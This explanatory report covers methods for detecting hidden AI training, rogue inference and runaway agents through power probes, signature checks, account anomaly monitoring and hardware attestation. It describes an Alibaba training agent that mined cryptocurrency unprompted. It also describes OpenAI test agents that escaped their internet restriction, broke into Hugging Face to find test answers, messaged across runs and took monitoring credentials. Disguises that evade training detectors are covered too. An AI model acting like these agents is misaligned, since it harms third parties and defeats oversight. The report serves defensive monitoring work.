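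Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, which isn't directly comparable with their own 98.2% because the tasks differ. They also report that WAVE's measurements add 1,200–5,300% to the running time. A request that normally takes one second would take 13 to 54 seconds, so no provider could leave WAVE running on a customer's chatbot. Occasional checks are more realistic, especially since the minimum-size test needs only two generated tokens.

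If a customer declares a model with 7 billion parameters but runs one with 122 billion, this kind of check could expose the false declaration. It would not distinguish a stolen copy from a licensed one of the same model.

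## Measuring power from outside the chip and checking declared work

If a regulator distrusts a company's sensor readings, it or its auditor can attach a separate instrument to the GPU's power cables. The company doesn't control this instrument, and the GPU can't do arithmetic without drawing current.

The alternative is to make the chips trustworthy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers this harder, because built-in security features have a mixed record and a hardware flaw usually can't be fixed after manufacturing. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. Auditors can add external sensors to chips already in use, and a simple sensor is easier to secure than a fast chip.

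### What a current probe reads

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that goes around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of the changing current inside it. They put it around the auxiliary power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a data-center GPU, and took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The coil provides only one signal, but in far more detail than the many slow signals available through NVML.

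The coil doesn't respond to steady current, so the auditor can't use it to measure the GPU's total electricity use. The detector relies instead on the pattern of changes in the current. It uses 30 features that don't depend on the absolute size of the signal. Twenty-two describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and eight describe how it varies over time.

Training stands out mainly because the current briefly becomes quieter during the optimizer update. The probe is fast enough to record the whole update.

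The probe took more readings than the detector needed. Nearly all the signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second, and the detector was still 95% accurate with only 38,000 readings a second, so cheaper equipment would probably be good enough.

Access is a bigger obstacle, because someone has to fit the coil inside the server, around all the positive wires of the cable, and then make sure nobody tampers with it, probably by staying on site.

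The company also has reason to worry about the probe, because researchers have used physical measurements of chips to recover a model's design and even its weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides agree on one simple, open design for the probe. The company could keep the probes off the internet, scan them and take apart a random sample. The auditor could put the probes in enclosures that show tampering and inspect a random sample of the enclosures.

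### Recognizing training from the current

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and multiplying matrices. They recorded each workload ten times, which gave 930 ordinary traces. A two-stage random forest, similar to the one Rahman and Tajdari used with NVML, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%.

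They then recorded 680 traces of training under four disguises. The table gives the detection rates for a detector trained without disguised traces, and for one trained on every disguise except the one tested. The ranges reflect differences among the 17 models.

| Kind of training | No disguises in the training data | Other three disguises in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% |
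| Three of the disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| Disguised LoRA fine-tuning | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Disguised LoRA fine-tuning, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The added rule works because the random forest summarizes the whole five seconds, whereas an optimizer update may occupy only about 1% of that time. The rule searches for the short dip in current that the update causes and checks that the dip contains mostly low frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule so that it added no false alarms on the recordings they used for calibration, but it did add some on recordings left out of the calibration.

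The probe's finer detail probably explains part of its improvement over the NVML classifier's 43% on disguised LoRA fine-tuning, but the evader in the NVML test also had access to the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp do not present their four disguises as a comprehensive test.

The disguises slowed training by 28–69% on the four models for which the paper reports the slowdown. Slowdowns of this size would raise the price of the $1,000 fine-tuning job to $1,400–$3,300 and that of the 10²⁶ FLOP run from $240 million to $330–$780 million.

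All the recordings came from a single GPU. The inference recordings cover models processing prompts but not generating text token by token, so they leave out much of what a chatbot's GPU does.

### One meter for many chips

Putting a sensor on every data-center GPU could require making and installing millions of devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that one sensor per server rack might be enough if the auditor can accept larger errors. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose metering the power supplied to a rack or an entire facility, because they expect agreements will rarely give auditors access to individual GPUs.

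A meter outside the chip misses fine detail, but the GPUs in a large training run work in sync, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. The rhythm drifts, partly because each training step has to wait for the slowest GPU.

Kimpson and colleagues track the rhythm with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. They divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculate which frequencies stand out in each. They then look for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from frame to frame. Inference shouldn't produce such a frequency, because the mix of requests changes at every step.

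With at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training at a false-positive rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. One of eight disguises defeated the new method, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of those runs. In small experiments, the evader needed 93–267% more compute to train a model equally well.

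These results come from simulated power readings, so the method still has to be tested on a real cluster. Other equipment whose power draw has a similar rhythm could also trigger a false detection.

Power readings are much worse at limiting how much hidden computing a chip could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports measurements on an NVIDIA A100 in which the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the number format. Even if the auditor knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, an operation may take anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The auditor has to accept any total that honest work could have produced. If the declared work was at the cheap end of the range, the difference could have powered hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each:

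hidden work ≤ declared work × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

Both amounts are shares of what the chip could do at 16 bits in the whole period, and the 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power it uses when idle. The hidden work also has to fit into the remaining time, during which the chip could do 8-bit operations at twice the speed:

hidden work ≤ 2 × (1 − declared work)

The worst case for the auditor is declared work of 0.42, where both formulas give 1.16. The auditor then can't use the meter to rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the operations the chip could have done at 16 bits in the entire period. This is an upper limit, and the researchers constructed a schedule that hid 0.41. If the auditor has other information and can re-run the declared work under known conditions, the limit falls as low as 0.059, so a declaration is very useful when the auditor can check it.

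### The signature check

Scher and Thiergart proposed checking chips against recordings of the work their operator has declared. This is called a signature check, and it works as follows:

1. The operator declares the workloads it intends to run.
2. It runs them on its own chips while an inspector, who has temporary access to the code, confirms what they are.
3. The inspector records the chips' power draw or other activity. These recordings are the reference.
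4. From then on, the inspector only compares new measurements with the reference, without access to the code.
5. If the measurements no longer match, or the operator changes its workloads substantially, the inspector looks at the code again.

The inspector needs no examples of forbidden work. Evasion should also be harder than with a classifier, because hidden training has to resemble the particular work the operator declared, not just look unlike training. However, the inspector needs access to code, which may be among the operator's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country, but warn that inspectors may have difficulty confirming that the code they see is the code that is running.

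Kimpson found no earlier experiment testing a signature check on external measurements, so he ran one for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 with a small language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was processing prompts, generating tokens and idling.

His detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits a set of recordings at random until each one is separated from the rest. Unusual recordings take fewer splits to separate, so they get higher scores. Kimpson trained it only on recordings of declared work, then set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of a separate set of declared recordings exceeded.

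The detector scores five-second windows, with a new window starting every second. It raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

Kimpson's detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing hidden training, across five kinds of disguise, in recordings from the days when he was developing the method. On a separate test day, he hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the detector found all the other 188. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

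The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time. It raised none during the 28.5 minutes of inference, though with so little data the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

The margin between declared work and training was also small. The threshold was 0.629, and the lowest score from the hidden run most similar to declared work was 0.658. Kimpson estimated that different calibration recordings could raise the threshold to 0.641. His tests didn't include the disguised LoRA fine-tuning that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, or an evader who adapted to the detector.

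An alarm means only that the GPU ran something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and the score did not distinguish these programs from training. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which calls for an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

### Loud and silent failure

The signature check depends on the quality of its reference recording. If the recording omits a workload, or the operator trains a model while it is being made, the monitor may raise alarms on declared work, so the auditor knows something is wrong. It may instead miss hidden training and, like a working monitor, raise no alarms on declared work.

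The reference consists of the recordings the detector learns from and the recordings that set the threshold. Kimpson introduced different faults into each.

| Fault in the reference | Effect on detecting training | Effect on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Finds all 188 hidden episodes | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Idle and prompt processing missing from both parts | Flags it, but is already in alarm when 164 of the 188 episodes begin | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
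| The same work missing from the learning recordings, but idle present in the threshold recordings | Misses all 188 episodes | No alarms | Silent |
| Training in 5% of the threshold recordings | Misses the hardest hidden run completely | Fewer flags | Silent |
| Training in 7% of the learning recordings | Misses a run of full fine-tuning, even undisguised | No extra flags | Silent |

If the reference recordings omit a workload, the detector usually flags that workload as foreign, which makes the omission easy to notice. The omission is harder to notice when the workload is missing only from the recordings the detector learns from. If idle time is missing there, the detector gives it high scores, and the threshold must rise to let most of the idle recordings through. In Kimpson's test, this raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, which was above the scores of hidden training. An inspector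 could cause this by accident by forgetting to include idle time in the learning recordings.

A contaminated reference causes detection to fail without warning. If the recordings used to set the threshold include AI training, they raise the threshold in the same way. If the recordings the detector learns from include it, the detector learns to treat training as normal.

### Guarding against a bad reference

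Most importantly, the auditor has to make sure that the operator can't train anything during the recordings for either part of the reference, because a small amount of training in either can make the detector miss some kinds of training. Kimpson recorded his own honest runs, so he did not test how an auditor would guarantee this. He compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is a real warhead.

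The auditor should also record reference measurements on several days. In a rough test with references taken from a few minutes of a single run, the detector flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the same workload on other days. A reference from one session would therefore cause many false alarms. Testing the monitor on declared workloads left out of the reference can show how it handles an incomplete reference, though a raised threshold can hide the problem.

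A direct way to expose a silent failure is to run known training and check whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of undisguised training, while the one that had idle periods only in the recordings used to set its threshold flagged 0.17%. One such test would have exposed the second monitor's failure.

Passing the test is weaker evidence. When training made up 5% of the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged at least 99.66% of undisguised training, which scored above even the raised threshold, but it missed the hardest hidden run entirely. When the learning recordings contained 7% training, the monitor missed full fine-tuning but still flagged all LoRA fine-tuning, so it would have passed a test that used only LoRA.

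The auditor therefore has to test the detector on several kinds of known training, including some that resembles declared work as closely as an evader could manage. This removes part of the method's advantage, because the auditor still needs examples of disguised training for testing, even though the detector can learn without them.

### Comparing the two methods

A classifier and a signature check can use the same probe, so they need the same physical access. The signature check also needs access to the code, at least while inspectors make the reference. A classifier doesn't need access to the code on the monitored chips, but someone has to collect many examples of training, inference and disguised workloads elsewhere.

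On the same H200, a classifier that Kimpson trained on his own recordings detected hidden training about as well as the signature check. He left each disguise out of the training data when testing on it. The classifier also found all 188 episodes, and it flagged every window of hidden training except under one disguise, where it flagged as few as 76%. It raised three false alarms in the 28.5 minutes of inference, while the signature check raised none. But it was trained on declared work from the chip it was monitoring, an advantage a regulator's classifier would often lack.

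Classifiers were less accurate on recordings from a different source than their training data. Kimpson trained two on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on his own. One was trained only on ordinary work and missed a hidden run. The other was also trained on disguised work and caught every hidden run, but it classified 100% of declared prompt processing as training. Both sets of recordings came from the same model of GPU, so different GPU hardware can't be the main explanation. Some of the errors may come from differences in the measuring equipment, since Kimpson's version was only 91% accurate on the original recordings.

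The signature check avoids this problem by recording its reference on the chips it will monitor. The problem would return if inspectors recorded the reference on their own hardware, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes to reduce their access to the operator's hardware.

Both methods become expensive with many chips. At Kimpson's sampling rate, each probe produces about 0.4 MB per second, so probes on 29,000 GPUs would produce nearly 12 GB per second. The system would have to analyze most of this data on site and send out only the results. A meter for each rack or building would be much cheaper, but nobody has tested a signature check on several GPUs that share one probe.

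Cloud providers have less need for an external probe, because they own the hardware and a tenant on a virtual server can't replace the host's sensor readings. A signature check on those readings would suit them badly. A tenant that installed a new program would probably set off an alarm, just as the detector flagged all prompt processing when Kimpson left it out of the reference.

Kimpson's reference for one small model consisted of six recordings and took 1.4 hours. If a provider had 2,000 tenants with one model each, making references for all of them would take about 2,800 hours, and the provider would have to make a new one whenever a tenant changed its software. It would also need to inspect its customers' code. A classifier is more practical because it can accept a new program without a new recording, although its false-positive rate on programs absent from its training data is uncertain.

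A signature check is better suited to a data center with a short, stable list of permitted work, such as one that an international agreement restricts to running a few named models. It might also reveal an undeclared model running inference, which a training detector would not flag, but Kimpson did not test this.

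## Spotting stolen accounts, hijacked machines and runaway agents

A signature check requires customers to declare which work is permitted, and most cloud customers never do. But a provider has a record of what each customer did last month, so anomaly monitoring can compare the current activity of an account or machine with its past activity and raise an alarm when they differ too much.

Comparing an account's activity with its own history suits the detection of illicit inference, which a classifier cannot distinguish from lawful inference. Suppose an accounting firm has rented the same two database servers for three years, and one night its account starts running a large language model in a region the firm has never used. The work is suspicious only because it differs from what the firm has done before.

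### Comparing an account with its own past

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record a baseline. For each account, the provider stores a few months of figures on spending, GPU-hours, data transfers and logins. For each machine, it stores power draw and the addresses the machine contacts. The owner can add a list of the programs that normally run there.
2. Choose the signals to watch, such as those in the table below.
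3. Set a threshold for how far a signal may move from its baseline.
4. Investigate the alarms. An analyst checks whether one harmless explanation fits all the signals, then asks the account owner. The analyst should use contact details from before the change, because a thief may have replaced them.

| Signal | What it may reveal | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| First activity in a new region | A thief renting machines where the owner doesn't look | The company has new users there |
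| Request for a higher GPU quota | Preparation for a large rental | A new project |
| Jump in GPU-hours or cost | A hijacked account | A product launch |
| Large incoming transfer | The arrival of model weights | A backup or an ordinary download |
| New model-serving program | Inference on a machine that used to do other work | The owner has added a chatbot |
| Login from a new place or at an odd hour | A stolen password | An employee is traveling |

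A common way to set the threshold is to count standard deviations, a measure of how much a signal usually varies. Suppose an account averages 40 GPU-hours a day with a standard deviation of 6. A thief who runs Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two H100s around the clock adds 48 GPU-hours:

48 ÷ 6 = 8 standard deviations

Checking for unusual jumps in an account's daily GPU-hours works best for owners who normally use few GPUs, because even a small theft is then hard to miss. On a large AI company's account that averages 2,000 GPU-hours a day with a standard deviation of 300, a thief running two GPUs all day would add only 48 GPU-hours, or 0.16 standard deviations. No usable threshold would catch that, so the theft could continue for months.

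The provider also has to keep false alarms manageable. If usage followed a normal distribution, a threshold of three standard deviations above the mean would flag a signal on about 0.135% of days. A provider that watched ten signals on each of 50,000 accounts would then get about 675 false alarms a day. Requiring two signals to exceed the threshold on the same day would cut this to about four if the signals were independent. In practice, a product launch raises GPU-hours, cost and traffic together, so the real number would be higher.

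New accounts are the main gap because they have no past activity to compare against. If a rogue copy opens its own account and runs inference from the first day, inference becomes the baseline. The provider can compare the account with those of other new customers, but many of them also rent a GPU or two to run a model. If a thief is already using an account when the provider starts recording, the thief's activity also becomes part of the baseline, as with the contaminated reference recordings in Kimpson's tests.

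### Cryptocurrency mining as a precedent

Security teams have years of experience with one kind of stolen computing, cryptocurrency mining. Miners repeat a calculation in the hope of earning new coins. The electricity and hardware often cost more than the coins are worth, so criminals prefer to mine on other people's machines.

In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues built a detector from hardware performance counters (HPC), which are processor registers that count events such as memory accesses. The researchers recorded 28 events ten times a second on two laptops while each laptop mined one of 11 cryptocurrencies or did one of 11 ordinary tasks, such as encoding video or running a game. They made fifty 30-second recordings of each activity and reduced every recording to 336 statistics for a random forest.

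The random forest distinguished mining from other work with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. Five-second recordings worked almost as well. When Gangwal and colleagues tested Bitcoin mining software that was not in the training data, accuracy was at least 99.7%.

These figures are weak evidence of how often the detector would raise false alarms in everyday use, because the test set contained the same ordinary programs as the training set and no unfamiliar ones. The detector also failed to transfer from one type of processor to another. The experiments covered only mining on CPUs, although the researchers expected the approach to work on GPUs too. In a separate study from the same year, Gangwal and Conti detected mining from a computer's magnetic emissions.

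Mining is easier to detect than inference. A miner repeats one fixed calculation from a limited, public set, while inference varies with the model, the length of the prompts and the number of users. Disguising or slowing the calculation reduces a miner's income, whereas a rogue copy of a model might need to answer only a few requests an hour. Miners also tend to join pools that share rewards, and their machines have to stay in contact with the pool. Most importantly, hardly any business rents servers to mine coins, so identifying the work as mining is nearly enough to conclude that the owner didn't authorize it. Many businesses rent servers for inference, so identifying inference is much weaker evidence of misuse.

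### The Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency

Cloud companies now sell network monitoring that detects cryptocurrency mining traffic. In one case, the miner was an AI agent in training. *Let It Flow* (2025), which presents an Alibaba model called ROME, describes the incident in a few paragraphs on safety.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, perhaps a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

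The team then compared the firewall alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs contained the commands that had caused it. The agent had used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside machine. According to *Let It Flow*, the agent had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

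The match between two independent sets of records is good evidence that the commands came from the agent. The explanation that it mined as a side effect of reinforcement learning is more speculative, since the paper reports no experiment to support it. The paper also gives no date, duration or amount of money, so the delay between the first mining and the first alert is unknown.

GPU sensors alone would probably have revealed little, because training servers are supposed to be busy. The firewall succeeded because mining traffic is recognizable and had no legitimate purpose on those machines. If the agent had used the same GPUs to run a second language model, there would have been no mining traffic for the firewall to detect.

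### Anomaly detection from outside the customer's machine

A provider often can't install monitoring software on a customer's virtual server. *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien et al., 2025) describes Unveil, a system that uses only readings available on the host to find faults that slow an AI job without crashing it, such as a GPU that isn't getting enough power. Unveil wasn't designed to catch thieves, but a provider looking for them would face the same restriction.

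Unveil is unsupervised, meaning that nobody has to give it labeled examples of normal and abnormal work. It operates as follows:

1. Ten times a second, it reads about 400 measurements of the processors, GPUs, memory, storage and network.
2. Every second, it summarizes the last three seconds of readings.
3. Three detectors compare this window with all earlier windows of the same job. One checks whether any single measurement is unusual, another whether the combination is unusual, and the third is an isolation forest, the method Kimpson used.
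4. If at least two detectors agree, the window counts as anomalous.
5. Unveil compares the most unusual measurements with a library of known faults. If they match, it can apply a repair. Otherwise, it leaves a note for an engineer.

In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, the system recognized a GPU power fault in 33.6 seconds. Monitoring slowed jobs by less than 2%. The system also avoided a problem with Prodigy, an older system that learns from a recording of a healthy run. When Chen and colleagues trained Prodigy on one healthy run, it misclassified more than half of the readings from other healthy runs as faults.

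Unveil's library of known faults is hard to adapt to detecting misuse. Each of Unveil's three detectors is set to flag roughly the most unusual 1% of windows. With a new window every second, that is about 860 a day for each detector on each host. Voting removes some of these, and the library removes most of the rest, since none of the windows flagged during healthy runs matched a known fault. A security team has no such library for rogue inference, because a rogue copy can produce the same readings as a lawful one. The team would have to examine the unmatched anomalies, and even on runs with a deliberate fault, 60% of the flagged windows did not match the expected fault.

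Unveil uses the first five windows of a job as its baseline, so it may miss a stable fault that is present from the beginning. Applied to security, it might detect a thief who starts a second program on a busy machine, but probably not one who rents a new machine with a stolen password. For the rented machine, the useful baseline is the account's history. Chen and colleagues tested Unveil on research systems with at most 16 GPUs, where they could introduce faults safely, and not in a commercial cloud.

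### What people noticed in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. They were not supposed to have internet access, but they got online and looked for the test's answers, some of which they expected to find at Hugging Face.

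OpenAI later published a detailed chronology. It shows several opportunities to stop the agents, most of them before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access | The chronology records no response |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to the security test and let the test continue |
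| 5 July | A shared software service failed, and staff found an unauthorized administrator account | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems | It removed the intruder and announced the breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving access rights | Staff began stopping the test within six hours |
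| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compared records and found the connection |

Monitoring raised an alarm about the agents' scanning on 27 June, two weeks before they took any data from Hugging Face's servers. Staff correctly traced the scanning to a test of hacking skills, but it looked normal because hacking was the purpose of the test. The agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, eleven and a half days before the alarm that led OpenAI to stop them.

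An anomaly monitor isn't enough, because somebody has to decide in advance which behavior is unacceptable even during a test, such as agents from separate runs exchanging messages. OpenAI says that in early July its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board. It has since started to define which behavior staff must escalate.

Hugging Face noticed sooner. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. The company wrote on Thursday, 16 July that it had detected the intruder "earlier this week". The agents first obtained data from its servers on Saturday, 11 July, so detection probably took between two and five days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes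 on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend slowed it down somewhat, though the company doesn't say so.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender's questions about an attack from an attacker's, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A company that expects to rely on a hosted model during an emergency should check beforehand that the model will answer such questions.

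Even with these records, Hugging Face could tell only that the intruder was an autonomous agent, not which model it used or who was running it. Neither company had enough evidence alone to connect its investigation to the other's. The link emerged when OpenAI asked about credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI's server name and an outside storage account also appeared in both investigations.

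Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI did not contact Hugging Face until 20 July, after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. OpenAI says it made contact on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Both accounts can be true if Fortune's date refers to contact about OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI now has software that searches its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting, for signs of misconduct. OpenAI claims it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since OpenAI found that the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But the company made this judgment after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-positive rate. If the software wrongly flagged one run in a thousand, a million runs would produce 1,000 false alarms.

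This kind of monitoring is also available only to whoever runs the model. Hugging Face could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning. A monitoring system can become a target too. On 19 July, the agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Defenders therefore need at least one record that an intruder on the monitored machines can't reach.

### The application on Modal's cloud

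The agents used as a launch point the cloud of another company, Modal, which rents out computing power for customers to run their own programs. One customer's application compiled and ran code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login. Modal states that the agents ran their code inside that customer's container, an isolated environment for a program, and did not compromise Modal's platform or affect other customers.

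The Modal account belonged to a genuine customer who was deliberately letting strangers run code on the machine. Identity checks would have found nothing wrong, and the customer's spending might not have changed much.

The outgoing traffic was a better clue. According to OpenAI, the agents used the application to query other companies' services and later connected it to Hugging Face's private network. A program for compiling code has little reason to do either. The agents first ran code in the application on 9 July and were still using it on 12 July. Neither OpenAI's report nor Modal's statement mentions anyone noticing at the time.

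Modal advises customers to require a login and to allow only the outgoing connections a program needs. Restricting connections would help detection as well as prevention, because any attempt to contact an address outside a short list is worth an alarm. Suspicious connections are much harder to identify when a program may contact any address.

### Stolen access to accounts and models

The agents often didn't need to break in, because people had left working access keys in public places. On 10 July, an agent found 14 keys to Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and confirmed that they allowed changes to the accounts' data. A day earlier, agents had found a key to a storage account at another company in an archive of public text snippets. In May, other agents had found six Hugging Face keys. These incidents come from OpenAI's own records, which contain no mention of any of the keys' owners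 noticing.

These keys gave access to data and storage. When someone uses a stolen key to a hosted AI model, the inference runs on the vendor's hardware, so the evidence is in the vendor's usage logs and the victim's bill.

A vendor can apply the same procedure as a cloud provider, with a baseline for each key. Useful signals include tokens per hour, the time of day, the network addresses that send requests and the model requested. A key that a shop's website has used for short daytime answers should not suddenly be used to generate long computer programs all night. Keys shared by many employees or programs are harder to monitor because their normal use varies more.

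The damage depends heavily on how quickly somebody notices:

loss = extra spending per hour × hours until detection

If a thief uses $200 of tokens an hour and the owner finds out from the bill 15 days later, the loss is $72,000. If an alert disables the key after two hours, the loss is $400. A fixed spending limit also caps the loss, even if the thief's requests look exactly like the owner's.

First-hand figures on actual losses are harder to find. OpenAI, for example, gives no dollar figure for its agents' use of other people's accounts. It is therefore difficult to say how much of this theft occurs, or how much of it owners never notice.

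### Looking for runaway agents in public traces

All the detectors so far are run by someone with private records. Bollinger and colleagues proposed in June 2026 that outsiders could also look for AI systems beyond human control, using methods from open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. They interviewed 14 experts in security, AI and investigations, and listed 12 traces such a system might leave, with ratings for how feasible each would be to monitor and how much it would reveal.

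They give the highest priority to three approaches. The first is to collect AI conversations that users have published and search them for deception or disobedience by the AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents this way. The second is to examine internet records for unexpected connections or copies of a system, including traffic to the companies that host the strongest models. The third is to compare a system's reports to its operators with its actions.

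Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had validated their methods on a real incident because there were no confirmed incidents. The Hugging Face intrusion took place less than a month later. The agents acted outside their operator's control, but it was not a full escape, since the models kept running on OpenAI's systems. The table compares some of the proposed traces with what the companies have since reported.

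| Trace | Feasibility | Value | In the July intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users publish | High | High | None, as the agents were not talking to users |
| Traffic to companies that host models | Medium | High | Little use, as OpenAI was running its own models |
| Unexpected connections or copying | Low without a regulator's access | High | Present, but mostly in private logs |
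| Public code repositories and leaked keys | High | Medium | Present: the agents used both |
| Activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | Present: thousands of actions over a weekend |

Private security records at two companies exposed these agents, but the traffic that the proposal calls the most reliable place to look would not have. This is only one incident, and an agent that ran on a rented server and paid for a hosted model would produce more of that traffic. Still, the incident weakens the claim that all three priorities can be monitored without help from AI companies. The proposal is also inconsistent on this point. Its table rates unexpected connections as hard to monitor without regulatory access, and elsewhere it says that many of the most revealing traces are private.

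The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed also recommended looking for great skill applied to a trivial goal. This idea looks better in hindsight, because the intruder at Hugging Face broke in to get the answers to a test. However, an observer has to know the goal to see the mismatch, and Hugging Face didn't know it when it found the intruder.

Leaked keys are the most practical public trace to search for. The 14 keys were in a public dataset, where Hugging Face or a volunteer with a search program could have found them before the agents did. Either could have done so without knowing that an AI system was involved, and cancelling the keys would also have kept ordinary thieves out of those accounts.

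## Using hardware attestation to prove what is running

Attestation relies on a statement signed by the machine, whereas an anomaly monitor or a classifier infers what the machine is doing from its bills, traffic or power draw. The signing key is inside the chip, so an operator who controls all the software on the machine could alter a log file but shouldn't be able to forge the statement.

### One attestation, step by step

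Suppose a regulator wants to check an H100 in a company's data center. The check goes like this:

1. The key. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a secret key into the GPU. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check the chip's signatures without knowing the secret.
2. Measurement. When the GPU starts, secure boot accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU also calculates a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit changes. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
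3. The challenge. The regulator sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
4. The report. The GPU puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it. A report from last week would contain the wrong nonce, so the company can't reuse it.
5. The signature check. The regulator confirms that the certificate comes from NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it, then checks the signature and the nonce.
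6. The comparison. The regulator compares the measurements with approved values, which NVIDIA publishes in signed files. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a cloud service that makes this comparison and software that makes it locally.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items that an attestation result can contain for each GPU, none of which describes the job it is running. The items include the model, a unique identifier, the firmware and driver versions, whether secure boot is on, and whether the measurements match the expected values.

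The GPU's report covers the low-level code that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the operating system or the customer's programs. Those start on the CPU, which needs its own attestation. Intel describes a combined check in which its service verifies the protected virtual server and NVIDIA's service verifies the GPU.

### Admitting only approved images

An image is a file with the operating system, libraries and programs that a virtual server starts with. Suppose a provider rents out GPUs for inference only and approves a single image, which contains a chatbot server and no training software.

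As the virtual server starts, the processor measures each component and adds the result to a register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they start, so a program that starts late can't erase the record of what started before it.

Now suppose a customer adds a training library to the image. The table compares the two reports, with invented and shortened measurements.

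| Item | Approved image | Changed image |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model | H100 | H100 |
| Nonce | Matches | Matches |
| GPU firmware | Matches | Matches |
| Image measurement | 7c1e… | e09b… |
| Approved measurement | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Both reports are genuine and correctly signed. The GPU's part is the same in both, so a provider that attested only the GPU would miss the change.

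If a server fails the check, the provider can refuse to connect it to the network and can also withhold secrets, such as decryption keys. NVIDIA describes a setup in which a verifier releases the key to an encrypted image only if the evidence passes. This protects a model whose owner has encrypted the weights, but it doesn't stop a customer from running its own unencrypted model, so the provider would need the network restriction as well.

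Harmless changes can also make attestation fail. Installing a security update changes the measurement just as adding a training library does, so the provider has to approve each new version before customers install it. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users whose reference files fail verification to check that their driver and firmware versions are supported. An older version of NVIDIA's result format lists which measurements differ, so an investigator can tell which component changed, but not what the change does.

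### What a passing report proves

If the key has stayed secret, a passing report is strong evidence that the chip is genuine, that it runs a known firmware version and that the server started from a particular image. The report is not evidence of the job's purpose. A hospital that runs the same fine-tuning job before and after its licence lapses would send an equally valid report each time.

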